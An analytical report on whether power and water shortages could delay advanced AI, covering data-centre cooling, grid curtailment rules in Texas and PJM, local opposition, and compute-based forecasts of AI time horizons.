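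In a drought, the river may fall too low for the plant's intake. It may also get so warm that returning hotter water would harm fish and break the plant's permit. The operator then has to cut output, as the French company EDF did at several nuclear plants in the summer of 2022. Drought reduces hydropower more directly, because less water in the reservoir means less electricity. In August 2021 California's Lake Oroville fell so low that its hydroelectric plant shut down. A year later, drought cut hydropower in the Chinese province of Sichuan, which gets most of its electricity from dams, and the authorities ordered factories to close.

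On most hot days, an operator with both evaporative and dry cooling can use whichever is easier to get, water or power. Han and colleagues call cooling water a "water battery", because evaporating it reduces demand on the grid when the grid is most strained. When water is short but the sun is shining, the site can use spare solar power to run its dry coolers harder. The danger is a hot drought, when the water utility wants the data centre to use less water and the grid operator wants it to use less power.

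A drought like Sichuan's could shut data centres in one region for days or weeks. To hold back AI as a whole, droughts would have to cut power in many regions at once for years. Different regions usually have their worst weeks at different times, and companies can move some computing between them. Much of the new generating capacity is also solar, which uses water mainly for cleaning, or wind, which uses almost none. Drought is a bigger risk for places that depend on dams or a single river than for AI development worldwide.

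### Moving AI or stopping it

One of the world's largest clusters of data centres grew up in Loudoun County, northern Virginia, even though the local water system might not have been able to cool them all by evaporation. Han and colleagues estimate that the county's main water utility served data centres with about 4 GW of computing equipment in 2024. If they had all used evaporative cooling, they would have needed between 75 and 190 million litres on a peak day, and the utility had less than 115 million to spare. Most of the data centres use dry cooling instead, which needs more electricity, and together they took only 41 million litres.

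This makes it hard to argue that water could stop AI. The costs are also small. If dry cooling uses 8% more electricity, it adds about $47 million a year at a one-gigawatt data centre, or about half a percent of the site's yearly cost. Han and colleagues estimate that new water and wastewater capacity for Meta's Indiana site will have a one-time cost of about $270 million. For all the data centres that the United States might build by 2030, they estimate $2 billion to $58 billion.

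Time is a bigger problem than money. The Indiana water project will take about six years, and Han and colleagues warn that Meta's site may not run at full capacity until 2031. Even so, the site would lose little computing. Such sites typically evaporate water for 5% to 15% of the year. If Meta had to switch off half its chips throughout those hours, it would lose 2.5% to 7.5% of a year's computing. It could lose less by installing more chillers, if it had the power to run them.

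Han and colleagues cite a forecast from the consultancy E3 that within five years water will matter more than power in choosing sites. That is plausible for companies that want to use evaporative cooling in a small town. Local opposition over water can also stop a project, whatever its engineers propose. But a company choosing a site can look for a wetter region, a supply of treated wastewater, or enough power for dry cooling. Of these, only dry cooling avoids the water shortage almost everywhere, and it makes the power shortage worse because it uses more electricity.

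To estimate a rough upper limit on the delay, suppose that power is the constraint on AI and that every data centre has to switch from evaporative to dry cooling. At the Nevada rates, the same power would then support 6% to 9% less computing. AI's power capacity is growing by about 27% a year, so making up the loss would take about three to five months. The real delay from water should be shorter, because many data centres already use dry cooling and newer chips can run warmer.

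## When power or water is short, who is cut off first?

There are three main ways to share out scarce power and water: customers can bid for them, the law can rank customers, or politicians can decide case by case. AI companies do well in bidding because they can pay more than almost anyone else. In an emergency, the rules increasingly put new data centres first in line for cuts. Politics varies by place, but in the United States it has recently turned against data centres.

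### Who pays when power gets expensive?

Because electricity is a small part of an AI data centre's costs, households and other industries feel a price rise first.

Google signed a contract in October 2026 that shows how a rich buyer secures power. Gayed (2026), in *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*, an investment newsletter, reports that Google will buy 2,700 megawatts from Constellation's existing plants and 890 megawatts that Constellation plans to add by upgrading its nuclear reactors. Three-quarters of the power will therefore come from existing plants, and whoever uses that power now will have to buy from someone else.

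Two Cornell University researchers, Cheng Feng and Fengqi You, estimated how much data centres raised wholesale power prices in 2025. Arshad reports that the increase was nearly 20% in the southern part of California's Bay Area and almost 17% around Dallas. Wholesale power makes up 30% to 50% of a household bill, so a 20% rise would add 6% to 10% to the bill if the utility passed all of it on. Across the four grids in the study, data centres paid $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that their growth caused. Other customers paid the remaining $5.1 billion, and the burden was heaviest for poorer and rural households.

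The charges that PJM's market monitor attributed to data centres in the latest capacity auction come to about $94 a year for each person PJM serves, though businesses will pay part of that.

The IEA argues that data centres need not raise electricity prices. Much of a grid's cost is fixed, so if the grid has spare capacity, a large customer that uses power steadily can spread that cost over more sales. Where supply is tight, the utility has to build more capacity, which is risky because data centres often ask for a bigger connection than they use at first. If the expected demand arrives late or never, other customers may have to pay for what was built.

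The IEA and Cornell findings are largely compatible, because the IEA describes what could happen with spare capacity and well-designed charges, while the Cornell study covers grids where data centres paid only 38% of the costs they caused. Regulators can change how they divide those costs. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity and transmission in the United States, told the grid operators it regulates to propose new rules or defend their existing ones. FERC wants large new users to guarantee a minimum payment towards the grid, even if their data centres never open.

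Higher bills could slow AI indirectly, through the votes of angry customers and through regulators, who may cut off data centres first to protect households.

### The Texas rules

Grid operators can't rely on price to ration power in a sudden shortage. If demand exceeds supply, they have to disconnect customers within minutes or risk losing the whole grid. Engineers call this firm load shed, and the usual method is rolling blackouts. During a freeze in February 2021, millions of Texas homes lost power while nearby industrial sites kept running, according to Utility Dive.

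In 2025, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* changed the order by making new large users accept curtailment, a cut in the power they may draw that is ordered or agreed in advance. The requirement applies to customers that connect directly to the high-voltage grid after 31 December 2025. Before such a customer connects, its utility must have a plan and any equipment needed to cut the customer's power during firm load shed. Critical industrial sites and gas facilities are exempt. Utility Dive describes the rule as covering users of 75 megawatts or more, but the law's text sets no minimum size for this requirement.

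The 75-megawatt threshold applies to a second rule, which takes effect before any blackout. It covers new sites with enough backup generation to meet at least half their own demand. Once ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has used nearly all the reserves it can buy, it can make these sites start their generators or reduce demand. The law also creates a voluntary programme that pays users of 75 megawatts or more to cut back in an emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice.

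Texas's compulsory rule for firm load shed doesn't cover data centres that connected before 2026, so the law puts future computing capacity at more risk of being cut off than existing capacity.

The first test of the rules for data centres that share a connection with an existing power station came in July 2026. The law firm White & Case's briefing *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026) describes a planned 260-megawatt AI data centre beside a wind farm in the Texas Panhandle, a partnership between its developers and Google. The state's utility commission ruled that in a grid emergency the site must disconnect completely within 30 minutes, without compensation. Another data centre at the wind farm was already subject to the same requirement. Together they must be able to give up 525.5 megawatts, although the wind farm can produce only 265.5.

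The companies called this double-counting. The commission replied that if only one data centre switched off, the other would use the wind farm's power and none would reach the grid. The companies also said that these fast shutdowns could damage servers and cause data loss. The commission treated that as a risk the companies had accepted in return for a faster connection. Their site is also getting 933 megawatts of gas turbines that won't connect to the grid, so a company that dislikes the terms can still build its own supply.

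### The federal regulator and other grids

PJM tried to go further than Texas. In August 2026 it proposed that, from June 2027, new data centres of 50 megawatts or more would lose power first in a shortage unless they brought new generating capacity. PJM would also have stopped buying capacity for these data centres in its auctions, so connecting them would have cost other customers less, but they would have been more likely to lose power.

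FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October. It found that the plan intruded on the powers of the states and might be discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). Gayed quotes FERC's objection that PJM would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed". FERC kept PJM's definition of a large load and a register of such customers. PJM can file a new plan, but according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026), the question is largely up to the states for now.

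PJM also can't refuse new data centres. Its market monitor filed a complaint asking FERC to establish that PJM may turn away large users, but FERC denied it, RTO Insider reports. FERC called the complaint procedurally inadequate but accepted that it raised very important issues. It also noted that reliability standards require PJM to identify a capacity shortage but not to fix it.

FERC favours cuts that the customer agrees to. White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* (2026) explains that the June orders went to all six regional grid operators under its authority and cover users of 50 megawatts or more. FERC wants the operators to offer service they can interrupt, both as an interim arrangement while they build grid upgrades and permanently for customers who prefer it. Customers would pay for equipment that lets the operators disconnect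 them remotely. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, already offers 90-day studies to large users that pair with new generating capacity.

In PJM, a data centre beside a power station can also choose interruptible service. JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* says such a customer pays no charge for generating capacity, because PJM doesn't have to plan for its demand. At the latest auction price, that would save about $119 million a year on one gigawatt. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $23 million a day to own and run, so the saving would cover the cost of up to five full days without power each year, and connecting a year earlier would be worth far more than that.

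Most of these terms are still proposals. The operators filed their responses in November (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). PJM proposed to study new data centres and new power stations together in a one-year review, while other operators focused on flexible demand and customers who bring their own capacity.

### The emergencies of 2026

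The US Department of Energy can order almost any temporary change to the electricity system in an emergency. Until recently it mostly used this authority to keep particular power stations running. In 2026 it began applying it to data centres' backup generators, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*. These are usually diesel engines that sit idle unless the grid fails. Environmental permits often limit how long they may run, but an emergency order can override those limits.

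Seven grid operators asked for and received such orders around a winter storm in January. PJM's order, which was extended, let it direct data centres and other large users to run their generators as a last resort from 26 January to 2 February, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). The department issued PJM further orders for 18 to 20 May and 1 to 3 July. More followed in mid-July and September, and PJM had similar powers during a warm spell in October.

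The May order came well before the summer peak. Plants with more than 40 GW of capacity were due to be offline for maintenance when hot weather arrived, and PJM expected less than 5.8 GW in reserve, according to Utility Dive's *PJM gets emergency approval to curtail data centers, large loads* (2026). In *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality*, Souder (2026), PJM's head of system operations, says spring and autumn no longer give the grid much relief, partly because data centres' demand stays high in mild weather. This supports the worry that the Duke University study of flexible demand overstated the grid's spare capacity in those months.

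How much power data centres gave up under these orders is unknown. The Congressional Research Service says it is unclear to what extent anyone used the backup generators, but the American Public Power Association (2026) says that backup generation ran in February, when the department issued three orders for Florida. A data centre that switches to its own generators can still keep computing.

PJM also paid customers to reduce demand on nine days up to 15 October, according to EconoTimes' *PJM Uses Demand Response on Nine Days Amid Rising Data Center Load* (2026). Some of those customers may have been data centres.

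We have no record of actual cuts, so we can only calculate the most computing they could have stopped. In the table, we assume that a data centre has no backup and shuts down completely for the whole period.

| Case | Hours without power | Share of a year's computing |
|---|---|---|
| PJM's nine days of paid cuts in 2026, at an assumed four hours a day | 36 | 0.4% |
| A Texas freeze that lasts three full days | 72 | 0.8% |
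| All 14 days of PJM's January, May and early July orders | 336 | 3.8% |
| Worst case for PJM around 2030, at 13 full days | 312 | 3.6% |
| US projection for 2030, if few power plants retire | 270 | 3.1% |
| US projection for 2030, if many power plants retire | 817 | 9.3% |

The last two rows use a July 2025 report by the Department of Energy, which projected how many hours a year supply would fall short of demand. The department was arguing for keeping old power plants open, so it had a reason to stress the danger. It also said that grid operators wouldn't allow shortages that severe, and that the figures instead represent data centres that couldn't be built. If operators did connect all those data centres and cut them off in every hour of shortage, the centres would still run for more than 90% of the year, assuming those cuts were enough to end the shortage.

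In 2026, data centres in PJM took 3 GW of demand off the grid within seconds without being ordered to, according to *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026). This was the year's largest sudden drop in data centre demand in PJM, and it was more than a quarter of the roughly 11 GW of data centre demand connected there by October. Data centres often switch to batteries and generators automatically when the voltage dips. The drop shows that they can disconnect quickly, but doing so endangers the grid, because too much supply can be as harmful as too little. Regulators are therefore likely to require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances.

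### Disputes over water

Price matters less in deciding who gets water. Utilities generally set their rates to recover costs rather than to balance supply and demand, and water is such a small expense for a data centre that a higher rate wouldn't make it use less.

Legal priority for water varies by place. In much of the western United States, whoever first used a river's water has the oldest right, and in a drought the holders of the newest rights are cut off first. California law also ranks domestic use highest and irrigation second. But a data centre that buys water from a city relies on the city's rights, which may be very old. The city decides which customers must cut back, and often restricts lawn watering first.

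Most disputes therefore come before construction, when a city can still refuse to supply the site. In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a large data centre. Annexation would have given the site city water. The developer switched to air cooling and pursued the project outside the city. In 2024 a Chilean court partly revoked the permit for a Google data centre in Santiago over concerns about the local aquifer, and Google said it would start again with an air-cooled design. In both cases the switch to air cooling increased the amount of electricity the data centre would need.

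### Ireland, Amsterdam and Singapore

Three places restricted data centres well before the current wave of opposition in America, so we can see what happened next.

New data centres around Dublin had little chance of a grid connection after Ireland's energy regulator tightened its rules in November 2021. The rules didn't affect sites that already had contracts, many of which were still adding servers. Data centres' share of Irish electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024. In December 2025 the regulator allowed new connections again, on condition that data centres provide generation or storage to match their demand and get most of their electricity from new Irish renewables. Some developers had meanwhile looked to other European cities or to their own gas plants.

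Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer stopped approving data centres in July 2019 because they were running out of land and grid capacity. About a year later, they replaced the pause with limits on where data centres could go and how much power they could use. The Dutch government followed in 2022 with a nine-month pause on the largest sites, then restricted them to a few locations. That rule mainly steered them to the north of the country.

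Singapore had the strictest policy. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when existing ones used about 7% of its electricity, and began accepting applications again in 2022. In the first round, in 2023, it chose four proposals with a total of about 80 megawatts. Developers went across the strait to Johor in Malaysia, which had only about 10 megawatts of data centres in 2021 but more than a gigawatt in operation, under construction or planned by 2024.

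None of these restrictions visibly reduced the world's computing capacity. But most date from a time when data centres were smaller and few other places objected to them, so moving elsewhere may be harder now.

### American voters and governors

On 3 November 2026, US voters voted against data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, Arshad reports. In a University of Pennsylvania survey that summer, 61% of adults, and 70% of those under 30, opposed new data centres in their area. Ballot measures tend to appear where opponents have already organised, so the survey is a better guide to opinion in the average county. Its 61% majority suggests that opponents could win in many more places if they got the question onto the ballot.

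The best-known count of stalled projects comes from Data Center Watch, run by the AI security company 10a Labs. It found that local opposition had blocked $18 billion of US projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. In the following three months, it counted $98 billion blocked or delayed. These figures cover disputes over noise and land as well as power, bills and water. They also include the full announced value of each project, which the developer would have spent over several years, if at all.

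A single official can sometimes delay more capacity than all these local fights. On 3 August 2026, the governor of Texas ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the state's grid, after some had failed to answer a survey about their power and water use. The grid operator, ERCOT, had more than 233 GW of requests from large users at the time. It postponed the next stage of a connection study, due to start four days later, until the audit was complete. The law firm White & Case stresses that the audit only collects information and doesn't change the rules. Still, the order shows that the governor of a business-friendly state was willing to make data centres wait.

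### Do local refusals add up to a limit?

AI companies need relatively few places to accept their data centers. If all the capacity that Epoch AI expects AI to add worldwide by 2030 went into one-gigawatt sites in the United States, developers would need about 70 sites. The country has more than 3,000 counties, so even if opponents blocked data centers in nine out of ten, more than 300 counties would remain.

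But most of those counties wouldn't be suitable. A gigawatt site needs land, fibre-optic cable, and either high-capacity power lines or a gas pipeline. A developer who moves also has to apply again for permits and a grid connection, which could delay the project by a year or more. According to White & Case, PJM expects its region to host up to 70% of future US data centres, so if several of its 13 states adopted strict rules together, a large part of the industry would have to look for sites elsewhere.

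Rules that allow data centres but keep them off the grid are a more serious threat. Some states have begun to require data centres to bring their own power, Arshad reports. Howden, an insurance broker, calculated that if data centres kept growing at their current rate but took no larger share of US grid capacity than they do now, by 2030 they would have to get up to 58% of their power, or about 110 GW, from outside the grid. Howden thinks this unlikely, and 110 GW is at least four times the on-site gas capacity that the IEA expects worldwide by then. If every state held data centres to their present share of the grid, growth would slow sharply, and companies couldn't avoid the limit by moving to another county.

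The Trump administration, by contrast, wants data centres to connect faster. The Department of Energy asked FERC in October 2025 to speed up connections for large users, and FERC responded with its June orders. One commissioner warned that FERC would take over more of what it has left to the states if they forced it to. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on the same night as the local ballots, but a national moratorium would also need President Trump's signature.

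A worldwide limit is even less likely. The United States and most other countries with enough power would have to refuse data centres at about the same time, even though each could gain investment by accepting projects its neighbours turned away. Local refusals will probably move a lot of construction and delay some of it, with the longest delays where a project has to join a new connection queue. These refusals could add up to a national limit if states copied one another's rules on grid power, which is more plausible after November's votes than it was a year earlier.

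### Deliberate caps

Some people want governments to deliberately limit AI's use of resources. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) make this case in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They argue that companies competing for growth will build advanced AI that also serves growth, at the expense of people and the environment. Their argument draws on post-growth economics, whose proponents want rich countries to pursue wellbeing within environmental limits instead of economic growth.

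O'Neill and colleagues argue for caps because of the rebound effect. When a factory becomes more efficient, its owner tends to produce more rather than use less energy, and they expect the same of AI. This happened in 2025, when AI's electricity use rose despite large gains in efficiency. A fixed cap would limit total consumption, which efficiency gains alone failed to do.

AI could still progress under a cap on its electricity use, though more slowly, because chips keep getting more efficient. At the present rate of improvement, a company that kept replacing its chips could double its computing roughly every two years without using more power. To stop advanced AI, a government would have to cap computing or restrict what companies may train. Even then, companies could move abroad unless other countries did the same.

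## How much would a power shortage delay advanced AI?

A power shortage would delay advanced AI only if power is what limits compute and less compute slows progress, and neither is certain. Any delay would also be shorter if advanced AI is already close, because a limit on growth takes time to have an effect.

### Which input runs short first?

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated the largest training run possible by 2030 under each of four limits: power, chips, data (the text, images and video that models learn from) and latency (the time that signals need to pass through the chips). Latency is a limit because larger models need more steps in sequence, so beyond some size a run can't finish in time however many chips it has. The table converts the results into multiples of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when it was released in 2023.

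| Limit | Largest training run by 2030, as a multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Power, with the run spread across US sites | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 5,000 to 300,000 |
| Data | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Latency | 150,000 to 5 million |

If training compute kept growing about fourfold a year, it would reach 10,000 times GPT-4's by 2030. Epoch AI thought this was feasible and expected power to become the limit first, followed by chips. But its estimated ranges for the two limits overlapped almost completely, so this order was a best guess. Epoch AI also left open whether anyone would pay for training on that scale.

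By 2026, chips had become at least as hard to get as power. A shortage of memory chips had developed in only six months, and the IEA expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. Delays from different shortages overlap, so we can't simply add them together. If a data centre has to wait until January 2028 for its chips, a grid connection that arrives in December 2027 doesn't delay it further.

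Money may be the next limit, because spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's compute. They have some room left to do this, because the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the total at the end of 2025. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to rent the whole of xAI's first Memphis data centre, which gives it more compute without any new power.

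Once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, their own supply can grow only as fast as the world's total. Investment would then have to more than double every year to keep their compute growing fourfold annually. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI made the whole economy grow much faster.

The computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. In *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, Epoch AI still considered it feasible for the main trends to continue to 2030, and named shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons they might not.

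### How the Whitfill model works

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) offers a way to estimate when AI would reach a given level of capability if compute were limited. It measures progress by METR's time horizons, the length of tasks that AI can complete. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months. OpenAI's research compute, which covers training runs and experiments but not serving customers, grew at nearly the same rate.

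The model starts with two equations. In the first, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms:

*horizon = F(algorithms × training compute)*

If better methods let a developer get the same result from half the compute, the value for algorithms doubles. F can be almost any smooth function. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

*yearly improvement in algorithms ∝ algorithms^(1−β) × experimental compute^λ*

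The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A higher λ means extra compute for experiments helps more, and a higher β means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster as algorithms improve.

The rest follows in three steps. When two quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add up (if we measure growth in doublings per year), so:

*growth in horizon = elasticity × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithms)*

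The elasticity is the percentage by which the horizon rises when either input rises by 1%.

Dividing the second equation by the level of algorithms gives their growth rate, which is proportional to experimental compute^λ ÷ algorithms^β. This growth rate rises when the top of the fraction grows faster than the bottom and falls when it grows more slowly, until both grow at the same rate. Algorithms then grow at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that this adjustment takes only months while compute is growing so fast.

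Finally, suppose that training and experiments keep the same shares of research compute. Both then grow at the same rate, and the equation becomes:

*growth in horizon = elasticity × (1 + λ/β) × growth in research compute*

The horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so the elasticity must have been constant. If it stays constant, halving compute's growth rate also halves the horizon's. Whitfill and colleagues put the elasticity at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With those values, the horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as compute, which fits the record fairly well.

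The paper checks the constant elasticity on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, so compute should explain most of the difference in their horizons. A single elasticity explained 91% of the variation within the groups of results, and 95% after a correction for larger models that had too little training data for their size.

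The fit is good, but it rests on 30 data points from only two model families. Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and their direct measurements of Llama were less careful than METR's usual work. The gains also level off slightly at the top. The researchers call the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive.

### A month-long task in 2029 or 2033

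Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported in the press. Under those projections, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. An AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 rather than 2029, the date implied by the old trend. An AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend implies.

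The delay is longer at 80% reliability because those horizons are shorter and still have further to grow when compute growth slows. Delays would also be longer if the levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen results is real. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability would then arrive seven years late instead of two.

The slowdown in this forecast comes from a spending plan rather than a power shortage. But a missing chip has the same effect in the model whether the company lacked the money to buy it or the power to run it, so we can use the model for power shortages too.

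Suppose the best AI has a horizon of 16 hours, and we want to know when it will reach a working month, or about 167 hours. That takes 3.4 doublings. At seven months each, it takes two years. If the growth rate of compute halves, each doubling takes 14 months and the AI needs four years, so the delay is two years. More generally:

*delay = time left × (1 ÷ share of growth that remains − 1)*

If a power shortage halved the rate of growth, the remaining progress would take twice as long, so the delay would equal the time that was left before advanced AI. People who expect advanced AI in one year therefore have much less reason to worry about a shortage than people who expect it in ten.

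Added power accounts for about 70% of the growth in computing capacity at the largest data centres, and better chips account for the rest. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months (1.7 doublings a year), while the record for power has doubled every ten (1.2 a year). If power grew at half its present rate, compute would still grow at about 65% of its present rate, and the delay in the example would fall from two years to about 13 months. If power stopped growing, compute would grow at 30% of its present rate, and the delay would be more than four and a half years.

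### Horizons measured in 2026

The forecast already looks too slow for its first few years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and found a long-run doubling time of 196 days, slightly shorter than the original estimate of seven months. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) put the current doubling time even lower, at four to four and a half months.

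METR measured a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from then, the best model's would have been under six hours by May 2026. That month, METR added a result for Claude Mythos Preview, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours, which suggests that the best models were already near or above 16 hours.

The horizon was 16 hours in May 2026. It would reach a working month around mid-2027 if it doubled every four months, or in spring 2028 if it doubled every seven. Either way, most or all of the growth would come before OpenAI's planned slowdown, so the four-year delay for this milestone would largely disappear. Harder milestones would still fall during the slowdown.

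Faster progress is also a problem for the model. Horizons that double every four months grow eightfold a year, but OpenAI's computing power grew only about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025. If horizon growth has sped up without a similar jump in compute, something else is contributing, such as better training methods or help from AI.

The measurements also have problems. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This weakens forecasts that extend the whole trend from 2019, but it doesn't account for the latest gains, which came after AI had passed 30 minutes.

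ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how uncertainty about the time people take to do the tasks affects the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At one doubling every seven months, that would shift any forecast by about eight months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

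A larger disagreement is over whether benchmark tasks resemble real work. Naam argues that in daily use, AI can complete tasks with 80% reliability only if they would take a person about twelve minutes or less. If he is right, that length must double almost ten more times before AI can complete a month's work. At seven months per doubling, that would take until 2032, which would give a power shortage much more time to cause delay.

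### Do researchers or chips limit progress?

In their model, Whitfill and colleagues assume that better algorithms depend on computing power for experiments and not on the number or skill of researchers. This rules out a feedback loop in which AI systems doing research improve AI faster and faster on the same chips. They acknowledge that the assumption is contestable and that their forecast would fail once such a loop began.

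They also tried a version that includes human researchers, using an estimate that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth cuts the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because human staff can't grow very fast. If AI agents made the effective research workforce grow fourfold a year, as fast as compute, and a power shortage didn't affect them, the same equation implies that halving compute growth would cut the horizon's growth by only about a third.

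Researchers have also made many advances with very little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 training improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. About half would have been possible with eight Nvidia H100 chips, or with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Epoch AI put the peak demand of one H100, including cooling and other equipment, at 1.7 kilowatts, so eight would need about 14 kilowatts, and no plausible power shortage would prevent that kind of research.

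However, Barnett counted only published successes. Failed experiments also use compute, and so do later tests of whether an idea still works in a large model. Among new ideas that need a significant amount of compute, the amount used is rising about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the typical advance in 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s, which draw less than two megawatts. That is a tiny fraction of the power a gigawatt data centre uses, but a developer tests many ideas at once.

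*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a model in which research compute matters less. Quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of progress, and AI makes research more productive as it improves. At full speed, with compute doubling every six months, it takes 18 months in this model to get from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

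In Gan's equations, if compute growth halved, so that compute doubled every 12 months, progress that would otherwise take 18 months would take about 22 and a half. If compute stopped growing entirely, it would take about 32. Under simple proportionality, as in the Whitfill model, halving compute growth would stretch the 18 months to 36. The same slowdown could thus cause a delay of about four and a half months or 18 months, depending on how heavily research depends on compute. Gan assumed the key numbers rather than estimating them from data, so the comparison illustrates how much the disagreement matters but isn't evidence for the shorter delay.

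The best recent evidence comes from METR's work at Anthropic, which found capabilities improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these figures and reports METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration.

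Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that a doubling of speed from extra research labour rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks. He still thinks compute could plausibly become a bottleneck later, partly because some new algorithms may only work at larger scales. Because AI agents run on chips, a company can't add more of them as researchers during a power shortage without taking compute away from something else.

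Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of how much AI contributes to its progress. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. It credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both accounts could be true if AI's contribution is real but too recent or too small to show in DeepMind's overall measure.

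The evidence suggests that compute still matters a great deal, but that when compute growth slows, progress probably slows by less. The Whitfill model therefore likely overestimates the delay from a moderate shortage, unless the returns to compute are falling.

### What would happen if power stopped growing?

Data centres that already have power would keep running, and better chips would let them do more computing with the same electricity. At the present rate of improvement, about 40% a year, replacing four-year-old chips with new ones would give almost four times as much. This would still require money and a working chip industry.

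Better software would also reduce the delay. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* includes an estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing supported almost 1.8 times as much work as the year before. According to Epoch AI, the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

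Training also becomes more efficient. The Whitfill model implies that better algorithms multiply the effect of training compute by about 3.5 each year, though the confidence interval runs from about 2 to 37. These gains would slow if compute for experiments stopped growing, but they wouldn't end immediately.

Developers could also free up compute for research by serving fewer customers. If inference takes a third of a developer's compute, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of how AI power is split, stopping it would leave 50% more for research. At recent growth rates, compute grows by that much in only about four months. Taking over other companies' chips could add more, because the leading developers could roughly double their compute before they used all of the world's supply.

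For these reasons, Epoch AI expects no "wall" in AI progress even if the growth of compute slows sharply around 2029.

### Which forecasts would a delay change?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, gives some of the earliest dates for advanced AI. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly meaning that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. That standard is at least as demanding as this report's definition of advanced AI. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

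METR's work at Anthropic influenced these forecasts most, so they depend on evidence that outsiders mostly can't see. The forecasts have also changed quickly. In April, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, moved his forecast for an AI that replaces a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a later milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, before 2029.

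Nobody knows how long a horizon such an AI would need, so horizons don't settle the question. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) calls this a huge weakness of the method. Kokotajlo had already cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one.

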